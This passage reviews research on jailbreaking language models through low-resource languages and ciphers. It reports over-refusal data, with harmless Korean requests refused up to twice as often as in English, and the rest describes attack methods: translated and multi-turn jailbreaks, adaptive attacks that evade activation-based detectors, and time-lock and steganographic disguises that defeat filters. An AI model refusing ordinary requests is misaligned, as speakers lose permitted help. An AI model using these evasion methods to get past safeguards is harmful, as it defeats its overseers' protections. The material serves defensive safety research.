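Deng and colleagues also tested a defense. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write training examples, some showing refusals and some showing ordinary helpful answers, and translate them into the nine languages. Fine-tuning on these 500 examples cut the model's rate of unsafe answers from 10.2% to 4.0%. With the added jailbreak prompt, the rate fell only from 80.9% to 60.0%. In further tests, a larger share of refusals in the training data made the model safer but worse at ordinary tasks.

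### The same prompts on newer models

Two and a half years later, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the MultiJail test as part of *ROK-FORTRESS*, a larger study of safety in English and Korean. They collected 81,900 pairs of prompts and answers from 13 models in ten languages. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of the prompts in the three low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, which this time included English. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

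The table shows each model's unsafe rate in the low-resource languages minus its unsafe rate in the high-resource ones. A negative number means the model was safer in the low-resource languages.

| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
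| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B (LG) | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within 1 percentage point. Their figures support this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for Gemini 3 Pro.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the last three models in the table. The other ten have an average gap of −0.2 points. Llama 3.1-8B and EXAONE 3.5 are small models that came out in 2024, although the paper dates all 13 to 2025 and 2026. Mistral Large 3 is recent and very large, so developers cannot count on the gap closing as models grow.

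A small gap also does not mean that a model is safe, because it may give harmful answers equally often in every language. These figures are averages for groups of languages, and Lee and colleagues do not report how often an attacker would succeed by trying every language. The most alarming figures in 2023 came from that measure.

A second large test on MultiJail supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected ten answers to every prompt, 1.9 million in all. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which had an average unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models were often still least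 safe in Swahili or Javanese.

The researchers considered whether Grok looked safer in other languages only because it had not understood the question. They found signs of this in 2.2% of its answers, too few to explain the difference. On another set of prompts, English was again the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations.

The models answered each prompt ten times. In low-resource languages, they more often gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, which a single answer per prompt would not have shown. Two languages with the same average rate of unsafe answers can therefore differ in how much an attacker gains by asking again.

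Some of MultiJail's prompts and translations are flawed. Zhang and colleagues rated 45 of its 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found problems in 11% of the translations they checked, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. Bad translations account for some of the most extreme results, but across the dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was to handle safely in another language than in English.

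### Why other studies still report a gap

Several papers from 2026 still describe low-resource languages as a serious weakness. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) has the most striking numbers. It tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and reported jailbreak success rates between 93% and 100% when the models could answer freely.

The researchers measured these rates on harmless tasks. They surrounded Wikipedia passages with wording typical of jailbreaks and counted any answer without a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if the model ignored the odd wording and did the harmless task.

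*IndicJR* also includes 60 plainly harmful requests for free-form answers. The models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of these. An automatic search for a planted marker and for unsafe words found nothing in the answers of eight of the 12 models. Such a search can miss harmful content, so some of the unrefused answers may have been dangerous. The benchmark has no English versions of these requests, so it cannot show that the models were less safe in South Asian languages than in English.

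*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 and concludes that there is a "persistent multilingual safety gap". Its discussion of translated jailbreaks begins with the 2023 results for GPT-4 and also cites *IndicJR*. The review is a good guide to what researchers have found over the years, but it did not run the older tests on current models, so it does not contradict the replication.

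Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested seven models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they sent single translated prompts from MultiJail, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. English had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. With only 47 prompts, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

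They present this as a huge improvement on the 83% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili. The 83% must come from the prompts with an added jailbreak, because without it the model averaged only 14.9% over the three low-resource languages. The improvement on plain translated requests is therefore much smaller.

Conversations worked far better than single prompts. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people had led a model step by step towards a harmful answer. They also had people hold such conversations live, adapting to the model's replies.

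| Language | Replayed automatically | Held by a person |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Kiswahili | 62% | 63% |
| isiZulu | 49% | 62% |
| isiXhosa | 46% | 58% |

The high rates reflect a weakness to long conversations that also exists in English, which had the highest average in the automatic test. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa to poor machine translation, since native speakers raised them by 12 to 13 points. But human testers also raised the English rate by 15 points, where no translation was needed. The testers could change course when a model resisted, and they worked with only three of the seven models. Better translation may have helped, but this comparison does not isolate its effect.

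Translation can also make a jailbreak less effective. In the main part of *ROK-FORTRESS*, experts wrote elaborate jailbreaks in English and refined them against mostly American models. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, answers to the Korean versions scored about 10 points lower on average than answers to the English ones. When the researchers reduced the jailbreaks to short, direct requests, five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points, but five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points. So a translated jailbreak can fail even in a language where a model's safeguards are weaker.

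The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. The grading explains the extreme numbers in *IndicJR*, and long conversations explain the high rates in the African study. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of models, because on the same prompts some models still have a gap of 9 to 17 points while others have none. The choice of languages may also matter, but the large replication included too few low-resource languages (three) to tell.

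### Languages outside the tests

MultiJail has been public since 2023, so Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are obvious languages for a developer to check. It is not known whether companies trained their models on these languages in particular, or whether refusals spread to them as the models became better at languages in general. General improvement would suggest that the models also refuse in other languages, while a patch for these three would be little evidence of that.

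In 2023, Google Translate already covered 77 low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues trained and tested their repair on the same nine languages, so their results don't show whether it would help with the others. The results do show that a developer can close a known gap with a small amount of data, though the model becomes somewhat less useful.

The isiXhosa result is closer to the evidence needed. Neither MultiJail nor the 2023 study by Yong and colleagues includes isiXhosa, and no model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the single prompts. But the models' developers may have trained on isiXhosa anyway, and it is closely related to isiZulu, the language with the highest attack success rate in that study. Marx and Dunaiski also kept only the prompts that Google had translated best.

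Zhang and colleagues took another approach and asked how well results in some languages predict results in another. They borrowed a statistical model from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ adjusts this for the language. The term β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is the overall difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The number α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ is the same function as in the formula for a probe. The researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero for English.

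With a whole language left out of the fitting, the formula still ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. A predictor given only the language did little better than chance (53%), even when fitted on all the languages. On these prompts, the model and the request predict whether an answer is safe far better than the language does.

This is mildly encouraging for languages that nobody has tested, but the languages the researchers left out all came from their own list of ten. Even after the researchers allowed for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. Results from better-covered languages may therefore be too optimistic about the least-covered ones.

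Lemofouet and colleagues review some work that tests protection on languages left out of training. They report that CultureGuard, a filter that Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained on nine languages, also worked on languages outside its training data. This result supports a claim about unlisted languages more directly than tests on Bengali and Swahili do. Lemofouet and colleagues also warn that teaching a model a new language can weaken its refusals, even if all the new text is harmless, so a developer has to repeat the safety tests after adding a language.

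Even a filter that worked in every human language might fail on an invented cipher, because a developer can list the world's languages but not the ciphers people might make up.

### The cost to speakers

A company could avoid the problem by refusing every request in a language it has not tested, but ordinary users would then lose the service because a few attackers might use their language to disguise harmful requests. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, and nearly all of them would be asking ordinary questions.

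Models already refuse some speakers too often. Lee and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, and some models refused the harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. Refusals explain only part of the reduction in harm, since the answers most models did give were also less harmful in Korean. Over-refusal can be avoided. In *IndicJR*, nine of the 12 models refused none of the ordinary harmless requests when they could answer freely.

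Weak safeguards in low-resource languages also harm the people who speak them. Deng and colleagues point out that someone who asks a question in Bengali may receive harmful advice without trying to bypass the safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study by Inuwa-Dutse (2025) in which a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe. Test prompts translated from English are unlikely to reveal such a failure, because finding it requires knowing what people in the region buy and use.

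Translating a request into English and running the filter on the translation is less restrictive than blocking the language. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Bell and colleagues (2025), in work on abusive language, found this worked better than multilingual filters for most low-resource languages. As with decoding, however, a bad translation can lose information the filter needs.

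## What models' internal activity shows about disguised requests

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer but would refuse it in English may not have recognized the harm, or may have recognized it without refusing. The user gets an answer either way, so the difference shows only in the model's activations. Recognition here means that the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that researchers can read.

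A probe can detect a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise only if the model's internal activity still contains a signal of harm. If it doesn't, the developer first has to make the model better at understanding such text.

### Directions and scores

One can treat a layer's activations, usually several thousand of them, as the coordinates of a point. To find a direction that points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, researchers average the activations for each group, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length 1. A prompt's harmfulness score is then

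score = *h* · *v*

where *h* is the prompt's activations and *v* is the direction.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. In English, harmless prompts average (1, 1) and harmful ones (5, 4). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the model refuses any prompt with a score above 3.9, and that prompts in some other language have smaller activations.

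| Average prompt | Activations | Score | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | No |
| English, harmful | (5, 4) | 6.4 | Yes |
| Other language, harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Other language, harmful | (2, 2) | 2.8 | No |

The direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in English also separates them in the other language, but the harmful prompts in that language score too low to trigger refusal. A linear probe that uses the same direction, with a threshold of 1.4 for that language, would catch them.

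Researchers measure separation with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on a threshold. Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs. Adding 2*v* to the activations of the harmful prompt in the last row would raise its score to 4.8. Subtracting *v* times a prompt's score from its activations would reduce that score to zero. If such changes affect how often the model refuses, the direction plays some part in refusal.

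### Harm that the model detects but does not refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, applied these methods to three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same prompts, mostly machine-translated, in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each. Their low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

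On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused about 10% of the harmless low-resource prompts. Any response that was not a refusal counted as a failure, even a garbled one. On a four-option exam in four of the low-resource languages, the models scored between 23% and 35%, and guessing would score about 25%, so many of the responses that weren't refusals were probably of little use.

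The researchers computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and applied it to the others. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all, including some where the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores, as in the toy example.

Removing the direction at a middle layer cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although it had to be added in a larger amount than in high-resource ones. The removal result is better evidence because Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so a restored refusal does not prove that the model had recognized the harm.

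Aziz and colleagues then tried to repair the models without retraining them. A small classifier, which uses ten directions instead of one, labels each prompt as harmful or harmless. The system adds the harmfulness direction for prompts labeled harmful and removes it for those labeled harmless. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

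| Model | No repair | Repair using high-resource data only | Repair with 64 added examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The middle column is closest to an unanticipated disguise, because the defender has no examples of it. Two of the models improved a lot, but Llama got worse. Although the signal was present in Llama's activations, the defender needed examples in each language to set the threshold.

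After the repair with added examples, 94% of Gemma's remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. For Qwen, 68% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but the model still did not refuse. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts, and Qwen failed to refuse more than half of the flagged prompts. A system that blocked every flagged prompt would have stopped these failures.

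The direction might partly reflect a prompt's topic. The harmful prompts came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so the two groups differ in topic as well as intent. The researchers also tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The best classifiers averaged about 90% accuracy over harmful and harmless prompts for Qwen and Gemma and 71% for Llama. They did worst on subjects such as privacy leaks and misleading information, where requests are worded less alarmingly than those about weapons.

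### Languages where the signal fades

Earlier researchers had attributed the safety gap to models separating harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found some support for this. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by the amount of training data available. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar length and structure. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence became a request for a letter encouraging peace.

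Probes generally detected harm with an AUC of at least 0.85 in the first three tiers, which run from English down to languages such as Hindi and Swahili. They did worse in the lowest tier, coming close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers of all three models. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless prompts did not form distinct clusters at any layer.

The researchers also compared the direction that marks harm in English with the directions that mark it in other languages. The angle from the English direction was 40° to 65° for languages in the highest tier and close to 90° for those in the lowest. At 90°, the English direction gives no information about harm in the other language. But a probe that does little better than chance has an almost random direction, and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The angles for Yoruba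 and Zulu may therefore add little evidence beyond the probes' poor results.

The two studies agree about the third tier. Ifebi and colleagues found that the models often complied with harmful requests in these languages even though the probes detected the harm. They describe most failures as mixed, meaning that the signal is present but does not point far enough in the direction that leads to refusal.

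Both studies can be right, because the signal seems to weaken gradually. If a model is moderately proficient in a language, the signal survives but is too weak to cause a refusal, and if it has very little proficiency, the signal may be almost gone. The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper overstates their conclusion, which is only that a complete absence of the signal cannot explain many of the failures.

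The studies do conflict over Yoruba, which both tested on Llama and Qwen. Aziz and colleagues measured at the middle layer where removing the direction affected refusal most, whereas the near-chance results in *Minionese* come from late layers. The paired prompts in *Minionese* are also a harder test because a probe cannot rely on the topic. Testing both sets of prompts at the same layers would show which difference matters more.

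*Minionese* also includes prompts that mix languages or change the script. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that some script changes destroy the signal before it can lead to refusal. But their probe results cover only plain translation, and they call their evidence correlational.

### Why one attack works on several models

If different models represent requests in similar ways, one prompt may get past the safeguards of many of them. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreaks to the 313 StrongREJECT questions, collected ten answers to each prompt, and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT grader.

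Two models were compared using their activations for 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, every prompt was paired with the 100 others whose activations were closest to its own. The models' similarity is the number of pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either.

A jailbreak's success on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation between similarity and transfer as loose overall but tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

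Similar models often come from the same company and share training data, which could explain both their similarity and the transfer of jailbreaks between them. The researchers therefore trained models to imitate other models' answers to harmless questions, and found that both similarity and transfer increased. Imitation may also transfer safeguards. Angell described a Qwen model that began to refuse a role-play jailbreak after imitating a Llama model that refused it, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. This happened with only one jailbreak, so it may not generalize.

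*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) supports the idea that whether an attack transfers between models depends on how similar their internal representations are. Its attacks on language models' internal representations jailbroke the models they targeted but failed on others. In models that also accept images, such attacks could transfer when the models' representations were similar enough.

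Ciphers fit the pattern less well. The later version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al.) reports that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, and it attributes the success of ciphers to quirks of particular models.

Differences in decoding ability could produce the same result. Angell said in the talk that a model may misunderstand this kind of prompt and give a useless answer, which the StrongREJECT grader would mark down. A cipher would then transfer only between models that can both read it. If this is the main reason, ciphers will transfer more often as models get better at decoding.

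Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery suggest in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism within a single model. They extracted a vector from the model's activations for one class of jailbreak and used it to make other, dissimilar classes less effective. This is encouraging for defence against unlisted attacks, though the classes they compared were all known.

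### Detectors under attack

An activation-based detector can more easily catch disguises that people invent without thinking about activations. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for prompts whose activations appear normal.

The detector JBShield scores each prompt for harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak, and flags it only if both scores are high. Its developers reported a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B for attacks that add computer-optimized text to a request, even when they modified the attacks to interfere with the scores.

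In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted the attack more carefully and exposed a weakness that the developers' own adaptive test had missed. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, with a high of 53.4%. When they added JBShield's separate mitigation component, the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples did not solve the problem.

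The successful prompts left an unusual trace. Their alignment with the refusal direction varied from layer to layer in a way that neither harmless nor openly harmful prompts showed. Derya and Sunar built a new detector around this, called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the alignment at several layers and token positions, 15 numbers in all, and computes how far they lie from normal:

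distance = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* is the list of 15 numbers, *μ* is their average over a set of calibration prompts, and Σ measures how much each number usually varies and which ones vary together. A small deviation counts heavily if the number usually varies little. The calibration set contains harmless and openly harmful prompts but no jailbreaks.

Against the attack that had defeated JBShield, RTV had an AUC of 0.99. The researchers then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is a large improvement, but the same two people designed both the detector and the attack. They also note that Bailey and colleagues defeated earlier detectors that applied this kind of distance to raw activations. RTV may be harder to fool because the attacker has to weaken the refusal signal while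 keeping it looking normal across layers.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, also track a prompt through the model's layers. Their detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with a fixed reference set and records how highly harmless prompts rank among its nearest neighbours at each layer. They expect a jailbreak to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. A second program, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, so a developer could in principle use it against kinds of attack that nobody has anticipated.

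The researchers tested MTK with ten attacks on four models. On Llama 2 7B, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake. When attackers had full access to the model and the detector and adapted to both, MTK detected 85% of jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B. The two detection rates come from different models, so the 10-point difference does not measure the effect of adaptation alone.

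HiddenDetect, an older detector that compares activations with a single refusal vector, did much worse. Its detection rate fell to nearly zero under an adapted attack. The attacker got a harmful answer without being detected in 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

MTK's false positives would be a problem in a commercial product. A 5% rate means 50,000 false positives per million ordinary requests, and is a hundred times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for a production system that includes probes. Zhang and colleagues also took their harmless test prompts from two English collections. A harmless question in base64 or Khmer might look as unusual to the detector as a jailbreak, and these tests do not measure how often.

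### What small models leave open

This work requires access to a model's weights, and many researchers choose small models to keep the cost down. Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and the models in the two language studies date from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B, which both language studies used, had the largest safety gap of the 13 models Lee and colleagues tested, while most of the newer, larger ones had almost none. The failure that the language studies explain may therefore be rare in current commercial models. Larger models can also process more languages, so a signal of harm should survive translation into more languages, but these studies did not test that.

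The language studies give even less evidence about ciphers. A model cannot represent the meaning of a request that it cannot decode, and Llama-3.1-8B could not decode base64 in earlier tests. A stronger model might work out the meaning while it reads the prompt, and a probe could then catch the request before the answer starts. But the model might instead decode the text step by step as it writes, as Opus 4.6 did when Zhu and colleagues told it to decode first. The signal of harm might then appear only after the prompt ends. Both language studies took their measurements at the end of the prompt, so the same method could miss that signal. A detector would have to keep reading the activations while the model writes its answer.

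## Mathematical limits on filtering

A proof can cover every possible disguise, which an experiment cannot. Several groups of computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch them all. How much this matters to a developer depends on how well the assumptions fit real systems, and some fit poorly.

### Judging text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about the characters in a text from rules about its meaning. A program can easily check whether a text contains a word from a list, but most filters for language models must enforce a rule about meaning, such as "no instructions for illegal activities", which is harder.

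The difficulty is clearest when the text is a computer program. No filter can determine, for every program, whether it would ever delete the user's files. For any calculation that touches no files, someone can write a program that runs the calculation and deletes the files if it finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any such calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every calculation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs share or none have.

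Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists exactly when the rule it enforces is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for AI agents and also shows that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many.

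In practice these limits are weak. Real models have a maximum answer length, so the number of possible answers is finite, and a long enough list could in principle classify them all correctly. Nobody could write out that list, but the obstacle is its length, not undecidability. Amer and colleagues also point out that their theorem sets no minimum on how often a filter makes mistakes in use, since a filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts that nobody ever writes. This is reassuring about ordinary users but not about attackers, because they choose texts to cause mistakes.

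### Encrypted answers and divided tasks

Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument for texts of limited length. They assume that a harmful answer is still harmful when the model encrypts it for a reader who can decrypt it, and that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes. Any innocent sentence could then be the transformed version of a forbidden one. A filter that checks only the answer, and has no information about which transformations the user knows, must permit everything or nothing.

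The proof allows every reversible rule, including one that turns a particular forbidden answer into "The weather is nice today". A user would already need to know the forbidden answer to write that rule. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually lack this knowledge and would have to use ordinary encryption. But encrypted text normally looks like random characters, so a filter can refuse it. The result also does not cover probes or filters that read the prompt and answer together.

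An attacker may not need to disguise a harmful request. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, the attacker splits a harmful task into harmless parts, requests each part in a separate conversation, and combines the answers. A filter that sees only one conversation at a time may have no reason to block any of the requests.

Splitting works only if the attacker knows how the parts fit together. A model that can print the letters of the alphabet supplies the pieces of every text, but they are useless to someone who doesn't know the text. In theory, combining splitting with encoding removes this requirement, because a model restricted to two answers could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting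 a better classifier to solve it.

### Time-lock puzzles

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that filters usually need much less computing power than the models they protect. In the revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots have. They propose hiding a request behind a calculation that the model has time to do and the filter does not.

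A time-lock puzzle is a way of locking a message so that locking it is quick but opening it takes a set, much larger amount of computation. Ball and colleagues use a version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The solution is

solution = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who has only *r* and *n* must square *r*, take the remainder, square that, and so on, *t* times in all. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors are little help. The creator knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

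For example, let *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, so that *n* = 33, and let *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Squaring 2 ten times, modulo 33, gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. The creator calculates that 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and so gets the solution directly as 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use a far larger *t*, and primes so large that nobody can work them out from *n*.

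Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, though decades of experience in cryptography support the assumption. A powerful enough quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle. Other versions may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those.

### The theorem on prompt filters

The theorem uses computational indistinguishability, a standard idea from cryptography. Suppose a program receives prompts from two sources and flags some of them. Its advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags prompts from the two sources. The sources are computationally indistinguishable to a class of programs if no program in the class has more than a tiny advantage. The sources may still differ, as long as detecting the difference takes more computation than those programs can do.

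This limits how many attacks a filter can block without also blocking innocent prompts. If a filter blocks 1% of innocent prompts and has an advantage of at most 0.1 percentage points, it blocks at most 1.1% of the disguised harmful ones. To block most of the harmful prompts, it would have to block most of the innocent ones too.

Ball and colleagues begin with any model *M*, any suitably sized set of harmful requests, and any source of innocent prompts that are varied enough. They prove that another model *M*′ and a generator of disguised prompts then exist, with three properties:

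- When *M*′ receives the disguised form of a harmful request, it answers almost exactly as *M* would answer the plain request.
- On innocent prompts, *M*′ almost always behaves exactly like *M*.
- If the time-lock puzzle is secure, no filter that runs much faster than *M*′ can distinguish the disguised prompts from the innocent ones with more than a tiny advantage.

"Much faster" here means that the filter takes fewer than roughly *t*^ε steps, where *t* is the number of steps needed to open the puzzle and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. If *t* is a trillion, then, ignoring constant factors, the theorem covers filters that use up to a millionth of the time needed to open the puzzle if ε is 0.5, and up to about 6% if ε is 0.9. A developer whose filter uses 5% as much computation as the model therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether that is too little.

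The proof constructs the disguised prompts and the new model. The generator makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. After further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.

A language model uses random numbers to choose each token, so it can turn any string of random bits into an ordinary prompt. The generator supplies its own string, and the result might be an everyday question about gardening whose exact wording carries the hidden bits. The innocent prompts have to be varied because a short list of fixed questions could not carry enough bits to encode the puzzle.

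*M*′ recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the prompt as *M* would. A fast filter that could detect the disguised prompts could also distinguish the puzzle's bits from random ones, which would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

The ciphers in earlier experiments produce strange-looking text that a filter can flag without decoding, but the prompts in this proof look completely normal.

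Ball and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a model that shares a secret key with the attacker. In that case, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails if it cannot break standard cryptography. Someone would presumably have to tamper with the model to give it the key.

### The theorem on output filters

An output filter has more information because it can read the model's answer, but Ball and colleagues show that this is not always enough. For every model, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. By that measure, the second model's answers are harmful and the original model's are harmless, but no efficient filter can tell them apart. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

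The new model hides a locked message in an ordinary-looking answer, and the measure of harm depends on what the message contains once someone opens it. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, which represents the answer's real-world consequences. Those may become apparent only later. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

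They also say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize, as it is in many of the answers that worry developers. Instructions for making a weapon are useful to an untrained person only if that person can follow them, and a good filter should then be able to recognize them too. The theorem matters more if the attacker can get the answer in an encoded form and is willing to spend more computation on decoding it than the filter can.

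### From the theorem to real systems

The theorem's proof takes a model and constructs a different one, which searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle. It does not show that the original model is vulnerable, nor does it imply that Claude or GPT searches prompts this way or that an attacker could easily find prompts with the same effect on them.

Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may seem contrived, but give two reasons to take the result seriously. The first is that a regulator who cannot inspect models would need a filter that works for all of them, and the theorem rules out one that takes little compute. This is a good argument, though it has less force for a developer protecting its own model. The second is that flaws that seemed artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks, as in 2016, when thieves stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.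 This history justifies caution but is not evidence about any particular model.

The gap in computing power is real, however, and attackers can exploit it without a time-lock puzzle. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes later work in which a much simpler disguise got past the filters of several commercial systems. Zhu and colleagues found that some complex ciphers often evaded Anthropic's classifier.

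Quanta's headline still overstates the result. Gluch told the magazine that the result is "a resounding no" to the question of whether developers can align a model from the outside without understanding its inner workings. That is correct if "align" means a guarantee that holds for every possible model. A filter without that guarantee can still stop nearly all the attacks people try on a particular model.

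Ball and colleagues also conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, but their theorem does not establish this. It concerns the time a filter spends on a prompt in the worst case, and does not show that a filter with as much time as the model would succeed. It also does not address other safety spending, such as training the model to refuse.

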